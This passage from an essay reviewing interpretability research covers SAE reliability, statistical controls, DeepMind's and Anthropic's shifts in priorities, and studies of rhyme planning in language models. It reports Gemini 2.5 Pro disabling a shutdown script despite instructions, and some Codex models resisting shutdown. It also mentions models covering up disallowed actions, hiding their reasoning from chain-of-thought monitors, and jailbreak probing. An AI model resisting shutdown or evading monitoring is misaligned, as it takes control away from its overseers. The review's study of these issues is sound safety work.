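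It is also unclear whether "the right features" exist. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 possible features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They suggest treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of what the model "truly" uses. A paper that says "the model has a feature for X" may therefore partly be describing one run of an SAE.

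If a random network gives readable features about as often as a trained one, then readability has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is, on its own, almost no evidence of learned computation. But many findings don't depend on readability. The probes that read the Othello board failed on a network with random weights. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A method that gives plausible results on a random network needs a control, and findings that pass the control are much more credible than those that nobody has checked.

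### Treating explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues want to make such controls routine. In their test, a researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and gives each result a score, such as a probe's accuracy. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

Twenty random copies are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

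They tried it on three probing tasks, with 100 random copies each. For the first, they trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT. Presumably a random network still gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different vectors, and a probe can use that difference. In the second task, identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

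The third task was to read the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model. In its final layers, the trained network beat the random copies by about 25 standard deviations. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the standard deviation measures how much the random copies differ from one another, and they hardly differed. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The trained layers improved on this slightly, while random layers made it worse, so the model seems to have learned something about geography beyond what the word vectors contain.

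Passing the test shows only that training put the information there. Several explanations may still fit equally well, which Méloux and colleagues consider the deeper problem. In their example, a network has an input X that is 0 or 1, and two internal parts, A and B, that each copy X. The output is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that the output still equals X, and reports that A is the circuit. Another switches off A and reports that B is. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are the same size. To rule out the B-only explanation, a researcher has to set A to 1 while X is 0. The output becomes 1, but that explanation predicts 0. The same experiment on B rules out the A-only explanation. Large networks have many redundant pathways, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the competing explanations.

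Their general proposal is therefore to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher says which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure errors. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The best explanation is the one with the lowest error, and if several tie, the researcher should report all of them. In the example, the honest report after the first experiments would be "A, B or both".

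This is good advice, and it extends a practice that earlier formal tests of circuits began. It has limits, which Méloux and colleagues mostly acknowledge. Researchers can still pick questions that favour the explanation they prefer, though readers can at least see the choice. The advice also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. That is reasonable, since researchers would make few discoveries if they had to specify everything before looking. But the exemption covers a large share of interpretability papers, whose results should count as hypotheses until someone tests them.

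### Can anyone explain a terabyte?

Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and doubt that better statistics would rescue the project. They were responding to an essay in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that many of AI's risks come from our inability to understand models' internal mechanisms. They point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, the terabytes would be unnecessary. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

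The argument is convincing about complete explanations, but most explanations aren't meant to be complete. A kilobyte holds 8,000 bits and a terabyte about 8 trillion, so no paragraph could specify everything a model has learned unless almost all of the terabyte were redundant. Nobody could compress a telephone directory into a paragraph either, yet "it's in alphabetical order by surname" is short, true and extremely useful. Similarly, the finding that the Othello network tracks "mine" and "yours" leaves out nearly all of the weights but still lets people change which moves the network makes. One person also doesn't have to hold every explanation in mind at once, just as one programmer doesn't have to remember every line of an operating system.

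Their point about edge cases is harder to answer. They argue that much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and that these are often the dangerous ones. An explanation that is right 99% of the time may fail in the very cases where people need it. One of their examples is a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, the researchers found parts of the network that seemed responsible for a particular task, but these parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The explanation was incomplete rather than false, and nobody could have seen the gap from the original prompts. So partial explanations should come with some account of where they stop working, which few of them currently have.

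Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracking every molecule. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to control a model. This approach seems compatible with much of what they criticise. Steering along a direction is a form of representation engineering, and the directions in the Othello network are also patterns across many neurons. They object most strongly to the hope of working out a model's whole reasoning from its smallest parts, and they're probably right about that, at least for a person working without AI help.

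### Yudkowsky's demand

In October 2026, the same month as Cammarata's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, demanded that interpretability researchers predict an AI's thoughts in advance. His demand applies a blunt version of Popper's standard to what goes on inside a model.

Even Yudkowsky applauds one demonstration, which he describes in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*. Researchers asked a language model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it answered 9.11. Some of the most strongly activated parts of the model were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In dates and verse numbers, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

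The diagnosis came after the mistake, so on its own it would be just another story. Suppressing the activations was a real test because it could have failed, though it would be good to know how often suppressing other strong activations also fixes the answer. Meeting Yudkowsky's demand would also take a prediction written down in advance, and anyone could write one today and check it in an afternoon. The numbers 847.9 and 847.11 can't be dates, and no book of the Bible has 847 chapters. If the diagnosis is right, the model should make fewer mistakes on pairs like this, and the date and verse activations should be weak. If it makes just as many mistakes, another explanation looks better, such as that the model treats the numbers as software versions or just compares 11 with 9.

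One reply is that the full demand, to predict everything a model does, is impossible to meet. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it in its actual environment, because there may be no shortcut through the computation. This counts against relying on interpretability, but it also means that failing to predict everything isn't a fault particular to the field. The same essay allows that simplified models could make reliable predictions in new situations if their scope is limited, and those are the predictions worth asking for. If we only want the model's answer to a harmless question, running it is easier than explaining it. Predicting its internal states matters more when running it would be dangerous, or when it might give a good answer for a bad reason.

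Another reply is to start with something smaller than a thought. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) followed up Cammarata's essay by testing whether descriptions of neurons could predict when those neurons would fire. It also compared neurons with random directions, the kind of control the sceptics had asked for. It concludes that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation". This is better evidence than a gallery of top examples, because a description can make wrong predictions on new text. But it still falls short of what Yudkowsky asked for, because knowing when each neuron will fire on a given text doesn't tell anyone what a million of them will do together, and a thought, if a model has them, is presumably spread over a great many neurons.

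## The case for judging by practical payoff, and the reply from basic science

Some of the harshest criticism of interpretability has come from its own researchers. On 1 December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had given up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Progress towards that goal, including their own, had disappointed them. They now want to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and to get results within about ten years. They still see full reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several, but they would judge it by what it lets people do.

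### A goal, a task and the simplest method

Projects in this style start from what the team calls a North Star, a stepping stone towards safe AI, such as telling when a future system is lying. Nobody can study future systems yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task that they can attempt on today's models and score objectively. For lying, the task might be to catch a model that denies having faked a test. A proxy task is good enough if success would convince them that they had got closer to the North Star.

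They then try the easiest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. For example, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down while it was solving maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. From its chain of thought, Gemini seemed to be confused by two instructions that it couldn't both follow, to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. They had a hypothesis, tested it and stopped, without looking at a single activation. (The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not be the whole story for every model.)

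Google DeepMind uses "task" broadly, to include testing any falsifiable prediction derived from a hypothesis, as long as understanding the phenomenon matters for the larger goal. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, compared a reasoning model with the base model from which it was trained. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could backtrack fairly well once it had the "Wait". Training may therefore have mainly taught the model *when* to backtrack. If so, a base model steered into backtracking at the right times should recover much of the reasoning model's ability. Venhoff and Arcuschin tested this with a hybrid that used the reasoning model only to determine when to steer the base model into backtracking. The hybrid recovered a substantial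 part of the performance.

This is good evidence for the hypothesis, but it isn't a practical payoff, because nobody outside the project needed the hybrid. Proxy tasks fall somewhere between the two tests, because they require results that could turn out badly but don't require a user.

The team also lets researchers choose the task after they have the insight. That seems too lenient unless they write down the task and the expected result before running the test. But the team insists that the test shouldn't use only interpretability's own concepts. Showing that a vector built from test-like prompts changes how often a model blackmails someone is better evidence than showing that an SAE feature seems to represent being tested.

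### The SAE prediction that failed

Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers usually scored an SAE by how accurately it reconstructed the activations with a given number of active features. Perfect reconstruction would have been extremely useful but was never likely. The scores improved, but nobody knew what the smaller errors would let people do. The team thinks it learned little from the first six months of this work about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable.

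They learned much more from a prediction about detecting harmful requests. Some users disguise these requests with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safety training. An ordinary linear probe reads the activations h and computes

P(harmful) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, b is a constant, and w holds a separate weight for every one of what may be thousands of activations. If most of the jailbreaks in the training data involve role-play, some of that weight may end up on role-play itself, and the probe could then miss a jailbreak disguised as a legal document. A sparse SAE probe uses only k features:

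P(harmful) = σ(c₁f₁ + … + c_k f_k + b)

A probe with a small k has far fewer weights that can fit accidental patterns. Hitchcock and Sober had the same concern about overfitting in theories. The features are also supposed to be meaningful, so the probe should pick something like "request to hurt someone" and keep working when the disguise changes. The team therefore predicted that sparse SAE probes would generalise better out of distribution.

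Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the test in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, using new jailbreaks as the out-of-distribution data. The SAE probes did worse than the ordinary probes, which were nearly perfect. Beating the ordinary probes would have been difficult, but the SAE probes could have matched them.

A wider study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful*, had a similar result. They tried SAE probes where they might have an advantage: with little data, very unequal classes, wrong labels and shifted inputs. The SAE probes did not consistently beat the baselines. SAEs had also looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor datasets, until the researchers got similar results with simpler tools. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say this happened repeatedly. They were "initially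 tricked" by an encouraging result for SAEs, but the improvement disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline. They had wanted SAEs to win, and a group less persistent in looking for baselines would presumably have published the encouraging results.

How much the failed prediction should count against SAEs depends partly on whether probes built from meaningful features are more robust. Suppose someone was 60% confident that SAEs find the features a model really uses, and thought a sparse probe would win with probability 70% if they do and 20% if they don't. After a loss, the odds fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.3/0.8 ≈ 0.56, which is 36% confidence. But the 70% assumes that meaningful features make a probe more robust, and Smith and colleagues say they are now less sure of that. If the figure should have been 40%, the same loss leaves 53% confidence. Lakatos would call this assumption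 part of the theory's protective belt, and revising it may be perfectly reasonable. Still, the team has to accept either that its SAEs are worse than it hoped or that readable features are less useful than it hoped.

Another, more specific possible cause is that many features that seem interpretable fail to activate on some inputs they should cover. This can happen through absorption, in which a general feature stops activating wherever a more specific one activates instead. A "harmful request" feature might not activate on bomb-making requests because an explosives feature already covers them, and a probe that uses only a few features would miss those requests.

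The Google DeepMind team still sees uses for SAEs. It cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though not on English-only data. It also credits SAEs with unexpected findings, such as features that distinguish people and places a model can recall facts about from those it can't. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer instead of responding "I don't know", or respond "I don't know" to simple questions. The team recommends SAEs when researchers don't know what they're looking for, and building a dataset and training a probe when they do. It cut back its own research on SAEs because the results didn't justify the field's level of investment.

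The evidence that the team made this prediction in advance comes from the team's own recollection. That would be weak evidence if the prediction had succeeded, but people have little reason to invent a prediction that embarrasses them.

### Anthropic's new priorities and the goal for 2027

Anthropic has moved in the same direction, for partly different reasons. Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had historically focused on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

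DeepMind's team changed course mainly because it was disappointed with the old approach and saw new opportunities in more capable models. In explaining Anthropic's shift, Lindsey puts more weight on need. People mostly monitor models by reading what they write, and models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. Anthropic's shift is therefore not much evidence that full reverse-engineering was a bad idea, since urgent needs can pull researchers away from work they still value.

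The team is keeping some basic science, on how models think and how they generalise from training. One example improves the Jacobian lens, the tool behind the workspace findings. The original lens averages over many positions in text, some of which mostly add noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations, fit a separate lens to each group, and learn how much weight to give each group. In practice, this mostly means discarding the bad groups. The new lens was better at finding the intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning. This could one day help with monitoring, but the researchers present it as a preliminary result, not a safeguard.

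The shift is also relevant to Anthropic's public goal, stated in Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet that within 5 to 10 years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that could diagnose problems even in very advanced models. At the time, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, Anthropic had found about 3% of the model's features at most.

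As of early December 2026, Anthropic hadn't reached the goal. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese article on the update, reports that the company's methods for inspecting activations can catch some problems that reading outputs misses, but that the company doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. If "by 2027" means by the end of 2027, Anthropic has about a year left.

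It would also be hard to tell whether Anthropic had succeeded, because "most" depends on how many problems a model has, and nobody knows that number. It could be estimated the way ecologists estimate animal populations, by comparing two separate catches. Suppose one team finds 20 problems in a model using interpretability, another finds 15 by ordinary testing, and 10 are on both lists. If the two searches are independent, the total is about 20 × 15/10 = 30, and interpretability found two-thirds of them. The real total is probably higher, since both teams are likely to miss a well-hidden problem. Even so, if a company published numbers like these, others could check its claim.

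### The reply from basic science

The best-known objection is that great discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them. In the discussion under the DeepMind post, Richard Ngo, who has written widely on AI safety, asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. Ngo thinks that reasoning about impact and ten-year payoffs steers people away from the deepest questions. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, replied to Nanda by comparing interpretability today with the Venetian glassworks of Murano in the 17th century. People had wanted glass for windows and tableware long before anyone ground it into a telescope lens, and goblet makers could not have justified their work by predicting that glass would reveal the moons of Jupiter. Leo Gao also defended the ambitious goal, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*,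 four days after the DeepMind post.

The historical examples are real, but they have the same hit-rate problem. People remember Newton's work on gravity far better than his alchemy, though he spent much more time on alchemy. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The example of Newton also counts against only part of the pragmatic view. Newton couldn't have foreseen satellites, but his theory let Halley predict the return of a comet, and under the DeepMind rule that prediction would count as a test of understanding. Curiosity is a good reason to pursue research without asking what it will be for, but it doesn't justify failing to ask what would show that the research is wrong.

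Some of the best evidence for curiosity-driven research is in the DeepMind post itself. In a project that Lindsey supervised, Christina Lu and others began with a vague question, "What is the Assistant?", about the character that a chatbot plays. They explored for a month or two without a clear goal and found a single direction that seemed to represent the character. This led to concrete questions, such as whether holding the model at the assistant end of the direction would make it harder to jailbreak. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result, but not very helpful while looking for one. Nanda and colleagues agree that this approach works for Lindsey's team, which has good taste and early access to new models, but they doubt that most researchers can do the same. They advise others to stop exploring after about two weeks and look for a task. They accept that this may miss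 some rare, important discoveries, and that part of the field should ignore the advice.

A more technical objection is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that endorses the pragmatic approach, calls this the approach's main risk, and the DeepMind team raises it too. A lie detector that only catches a model thinking "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every careful liar. Tasks can also go out of date, as one commenter on the post pointed out. Researchers can often extract a secret by forcing a model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is". This beats more complicated methods on current models, but smarter models will probably recognise the trick, and a team that chose its methods by today's scores would then have kept the wrong one.

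*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that the metric will drive out understanding altogether. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and under the new rules they have to compete with methods that need far fewer and never look inside the model. The work that scores well will survive, whether or not anyone learned anything from it. The essay's example is NLAs, tools that put a model's activations into words. It argues that they fail by both standards because nobody can trace which part of the activations produced the description, and the description may be made up.

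If only the result matters, the easier method should win. But the essay has a point when the easier method won't keep working. Reading the chain of thought solved the shutdown puzzle in 2025, but it will solve fewer puzzles if models stop writing down their reasoning. A comparison of methods could account for this by hiding the chain of thought from everyone, or by giving it only to a weaker model, much as the DeepMind team suggests for simulating systems too advanced for people to follow. That seems better than giving up on baselines.

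The ambitious programme has also found new supporters. Cammarata calls for "rapid normal science" on the network itself, with AI agents running many of the experiments, instead of training a second network to interpret it. The phrase implies that the field is ready for Kuhn's puzzle-solving stage. If neurons are readable, one of the obstacles that discouraged DeepMind's team would shrink. Others would remain, such as self-repair, in which a network compensates for a part that researchers have switched off, making that part look unimportant.

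Supporters can cite a result from Goodfire, where Cammarata works. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model, its loss, or prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that relatively few neurons matter on any given input. But the result has the same weakness as the old SAE scores, because nobody knows which predictions account for the 2.9% increase. The model could be slightly worse at punctuation, or it could be worse in the rare cases that safety researchers care about most.

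### What the three views disagree about

The optimists, the sceptics and the pragmatists disagree partly about taste, which no experiment will settle, but also about four matters of fact.

- Do the tools surprise the people who use them? DeepMind's team thinks that discovery is what SAEs do best, while sceptics think researchers mostly find what they had already noticed in the model's behaviour.
- Do the tools beat baselines when someone has tried as hard to improve the baseline as the tool? SAE probes mostly didn't, but a method that loses at detecting a known problem could still win at finding an unknown one.
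- Can researchers forecast what training will do to a model? Lindsey wants interpretability to help anticipate this. It is a demanding test, because the model in question doesn't exist yet and nobody can simply run it to find out.
- Do the uses that companies have found depend on understanding a mechanism? DeepMind's team is frank that some of its favourite examples don't. It classes steering a model so that it stops noticing a test as work with "model internals" and not as interpretability, because the researchers were controlling the model and understood very little of what was going on inside it. If most successes are like this, they support the pragmatists' choice of projects, but they do much less for the claim that anyone has explained how these networks work.

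## Planning in language models

The best-known example of an interpretability tool surprising its users involves a two-line poem about a rabbit. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so there are two ways it might rhyme. It could improvise, choosing a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could plan, choosing the word before the line begins and then writing towards it. We can't tell which happened by reading the poem, because it may be the same either way.

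Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. They asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". They expected to see two parallel paths that met at the last word, one making it rhyme and the other making it fit the meaning.

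### The rabbit at the line break

The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its 30 million features stand in for many of the network's own neurons. They used these features to compute an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature contributed to a chosen output. They traced backwards from "rabbit" and found that an important part of the path ran through the line break after "grab it". Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

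The graph describes the stand-in network, so the researchers intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude ended the line with "habit". When they also injected a "green" feature from a different poem, the line ended in "green". Perrigo reported in *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* that Claude ended the line with "jaguar" when they suppressed the rhyming sound. The researchers tried the "green" intervention at each position in the text, and it worked only at the line break.

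The planned word also seemed to affect the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. Without them, Claude wrote a transition that suited "habit". The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time.

### What they discovered and what they predicted

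The researchers had not predicted that they would find "rabbit" at the line break. They had guessed that the model improvised, and they formed the planning hypothesis by looking at the graph, so the graph can't also count as a test of it. Their surprise still counts against the sceptics' view that researchers mostly find what they had already noticed. The evidence for that surprise is Anthropic's own account, published with the result, and a surprise makes a better story. But the account is plausible, because improvisation was a natural guess about a system trained to predict the next word.

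Each intervention tested a prediction that could have failed, but some predictions were riskier than others. Suppressing features that promote "rabbit" made the word less likely, which is not very surprising. Claude then chose "habit", which is a little more impressive because the graph had already shown "habit" as a candidate, though few other words rhyme with "grab it".

Injecting "green" was a much better test. If Claude used the line break only to choose its next word, the injection should have made "green" the *first* word of the line, or done nothing. Instead, Claude wrote lines such as "And all the world is wet and green." The position test was risky for a similar reason. An improvising model chooses its rhyme at the end of the line, so the injection should work best there.

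The researchers used the 25 poems to test whether the same two features worked on text that hadn't been used to find them. Since 70% of 25 isn't a whole number, they presumably counted 35 successes in 50 trials, with each feature injected once per poem. One published line from the "rabbit" injection ends in "a timid hare", so that feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

Lindsey and colleagues also labeled the features before measuring the interventions' effects, which ruled out one way of fitting their explanation to the results. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder missed the features in the other half or Claude didn't plan those lines, and we can't tell which from the experiment. More generally, attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So they had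 strong evidence that Claude planned this couplet, but much weaker evidence for Anthropic's broader summary that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead".

### Decodable and used

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights, so the follow-up studies used open models. They also needed a definition of planning. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two stages. In forward planning, the model creates a representation of some property of a later word, such as its sound. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words that lead up to the later word. In the rabbit couplet, having "rabbit" active at the line break is forward planning, and writing "like a starving" to reach it is backward planning.

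Some earlier studies accepted weaker evidence of planning, namely that a trained probe could predict a model's later words from its current activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this is not enough. If a model only ever output 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output far ahead, but nobody would call that planning. Similarly, someone who reads about a carrot and then "grab it" might guess "rabbit". The activations at the line break carry information about the earlier text, so a probe could learn to make the same guess even if the model hadn't made it yet. *Before the Choice* (2026) similarly cautions that a decoder used to find signals of possible future steps may have learned to reconstruct the answer on its own.

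Even if the model did compute the information, it may not use it. Suppose the line break holds a copy of the sound "-ight", but the model always takes the sound for its rhyme from the last word of the first line. A probe at the line break would work well, but changing the activations there would not affect the rhyme.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested for both. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and let models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families complete the couplets. They trained probes at the line break to predict each model's rhyming word, and trained other probes at the first token of the second line for comparison. In the largest model of each family, the line-break probe was clearly better. In Gemma-3, its advantage rose from 11 percentage points in the model with 1 billion weights (1B) to 38 points in the 27B model. In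 the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with 8B weights or fewer, they couldn't distinguish the advantage from zero.

Then they used activation patching. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activations at the line break from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, and counted how often the second line now rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, patching at the best layer gave the new rhyme 63% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. No other model showed a clear effect. The contrast is easiest to see in the runs where they patched every layer at once:

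| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could read information about the rhyme at the line break, but replacing everything stored there had almost no effect. The rhyme depended instead on the last word of the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme also depended on that word in the early layers, but from around layer 30 it depended on the line break.

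The study used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, and at the best layer the pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui rightly calculated their interval from the variation between pairs, since treating the 100 samples as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of about 53% to 72%. The exact figure for Gemma-3-27B is therefore uncertain, but the gap between it and the other models is far too large to be due to chance. A separate test, in which they steered the three largest models with average differences between rhymes, showed the same pattern.

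Ma and Rui also looked for the parts of Gemma-3-27B that carry information about the rhyme to the line break. Transformers use attention heads to copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Ma and Rui ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word of the first line. Patching the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but patching the top five together made the model produce the new rhyme 46% of the time. In a stricter test, they let the effect of changing the last word reach the line break only through those five heads. This gave 57%, about 90% of the 63% they got by replacing all the activations at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

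This is good evidence that a few heads carry most of the rhyme information, but the 90% rate is uncertain. Its interval extends past 100%, and five was the best-scoring number of heads on the same five pairs. With fifteen heads, the rate fell to 32%. It would be worth repeating the test on new pairs with the five heads fixed in advance.

This is also less than Lindsey and colleagues claimed for Claude. A model can represent the need to rhyme with "fear" without yet representing a particular word, such as "appear". Ma and Rui's patch changed the rhyming sound, and they didn't test whether the model also represented a particular word at the line break. Their prompts also included the first few words of the second line ("and hoped that"), so the model couldn't adapt those words to the new ending.

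### Is planning universal?

Maar and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They steered 23 open models with 1B to 32B weights and called implicit planning "a universal mechanism". To steer from one rhyme to another, they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines for each rhyme, took the difference, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at a single token. When they added it at the last word of the first line, every model started using the new rhyme, usually about as often as it had rhymed correctly without steering.

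However, this doesn't distinguish planning from improvisation. Changing the sound stored at the last word is much like changing the word in the prompt, so a model that improvises by using that word when it produces the rhyme would switch rhymes too. The line break is a better place to test for planning, because an improvising model is unlikely to use information stored there. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. They mostly agree with Ma and Rui about what the models do, but disagree about which result to call planning. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Gemma2 9B used the line break and Llama's 70B model didn't.

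The case for universal planning depends more on a second test, for backward planning. Maar and colleagues took a finished second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted "trick" and the whole first line, and had the model fill in the last word again. If the model had written the middle of the line to lead to an "-ick" rhyme, it should still produce one more often than chance, and all 23 models did so for their own rhymes. When the researchers had steered a model to a new rhyme, the middle of the line led to that rhyme instead.

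This is evidence against pure improvisation, but there is another possible explanation. Rhyming words such as "night", "light" and "bright" can share a subject as well as a sound, so an average over lines that end in "-ight" may partly represent light. In one case, steering towards "-ight" turned "Soaring above where true joy will sing" into "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". "Golden" might be there because the model had planned to end on "light", or because the steering had changed the subject. Pairs like "fright" and "fear", which sound different but mean nearly the same thing, would help to separate the two explanations.

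Hanna and Ameisen found clearer backward planning, but over a much shorter distance. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural ending is "an accountant". To choose "an", the model needs some information about the noun that comes next. The 14B model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time, whereas the 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a". Turning off the features for the planned word made the successful models worse at choosing "an". When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying those features by five often corrected it, even in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random features didn't help.

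Most of the effect disappeared when Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed, so that the planning features could act on the output only directly. This suggests that the "accountant" feature worked mainly through other features. The model also chose between "is" and "are" by planning for the number that follows the verb, as in "there is 1 dog". This makes it harder to argue that the model had simply learned "an accountant" as a single chunk.

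On couplets, the same models planned much less. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line gave the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the models didn't seem to choose the earlier words of the second line to fit it. With the steering still on, the model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original middle of the line as after the middle written under steering. The circuits suggest that the model instead retrieves the rhyme sound from the first line when features detect that the second line is nearing its end. This is close to the improvisation that Anthropic's researchers had expected from Claude. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models did seem to plan for short phrases, such as "in the night".

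The studies do conflict on backward planning in Qwen3 couplets. Maar and colleagues found signs of it, while Hanna and Ameisen found little, probably because their tests are sensitive to different effects. Maar and colleagues remove the first line and stop steering, so their test detects even a weak hint in the middle of the line, but it also picks up any change of subject. Hanna and Ameisen keep steering while the model chooses the last word, which could mask a weak hint. A small amount of backward planning would fit both results. Running both tests on the same lines from the same Qwen model would take few resources and would probably settle the question.

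### The rabbit test on smaller models

Two other attempts to reproduce the Claude result were more direct. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed towards a later word and if suppressing it early changed the next word, changed something in between, and removed the later word. No feature in the poem met these criteria. The features that pointed towards "habit" mattered only at the last step, so Gemma seems to have improvised.

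Their method did find planning in some programming tasks. In one, the model wrote a comma after the name of a list because it was planning to write an instruction to sort by item 1. Without the feature for "1", it closed the bracket instead. Another case is harder to believe. They traced the "2" in a formula for the nth tetrahedral number back to a feature in the model's first layer, active on the word "find" in the instructions. Language models process each word without access to later ones, so if "find" came before the name of the number, as seems likely, the feature can't have been a plan for that formula. Suppressing it may just have made the model less likely to write "2".

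*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) reported a replication in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As in Claude, injecting a new rhyming word worked at only one position. But that position was the last token before the rhyme rather than the line break, and even a model that improvises its rhymes would respond to an injection there. Jacopin corrected the claim in July.

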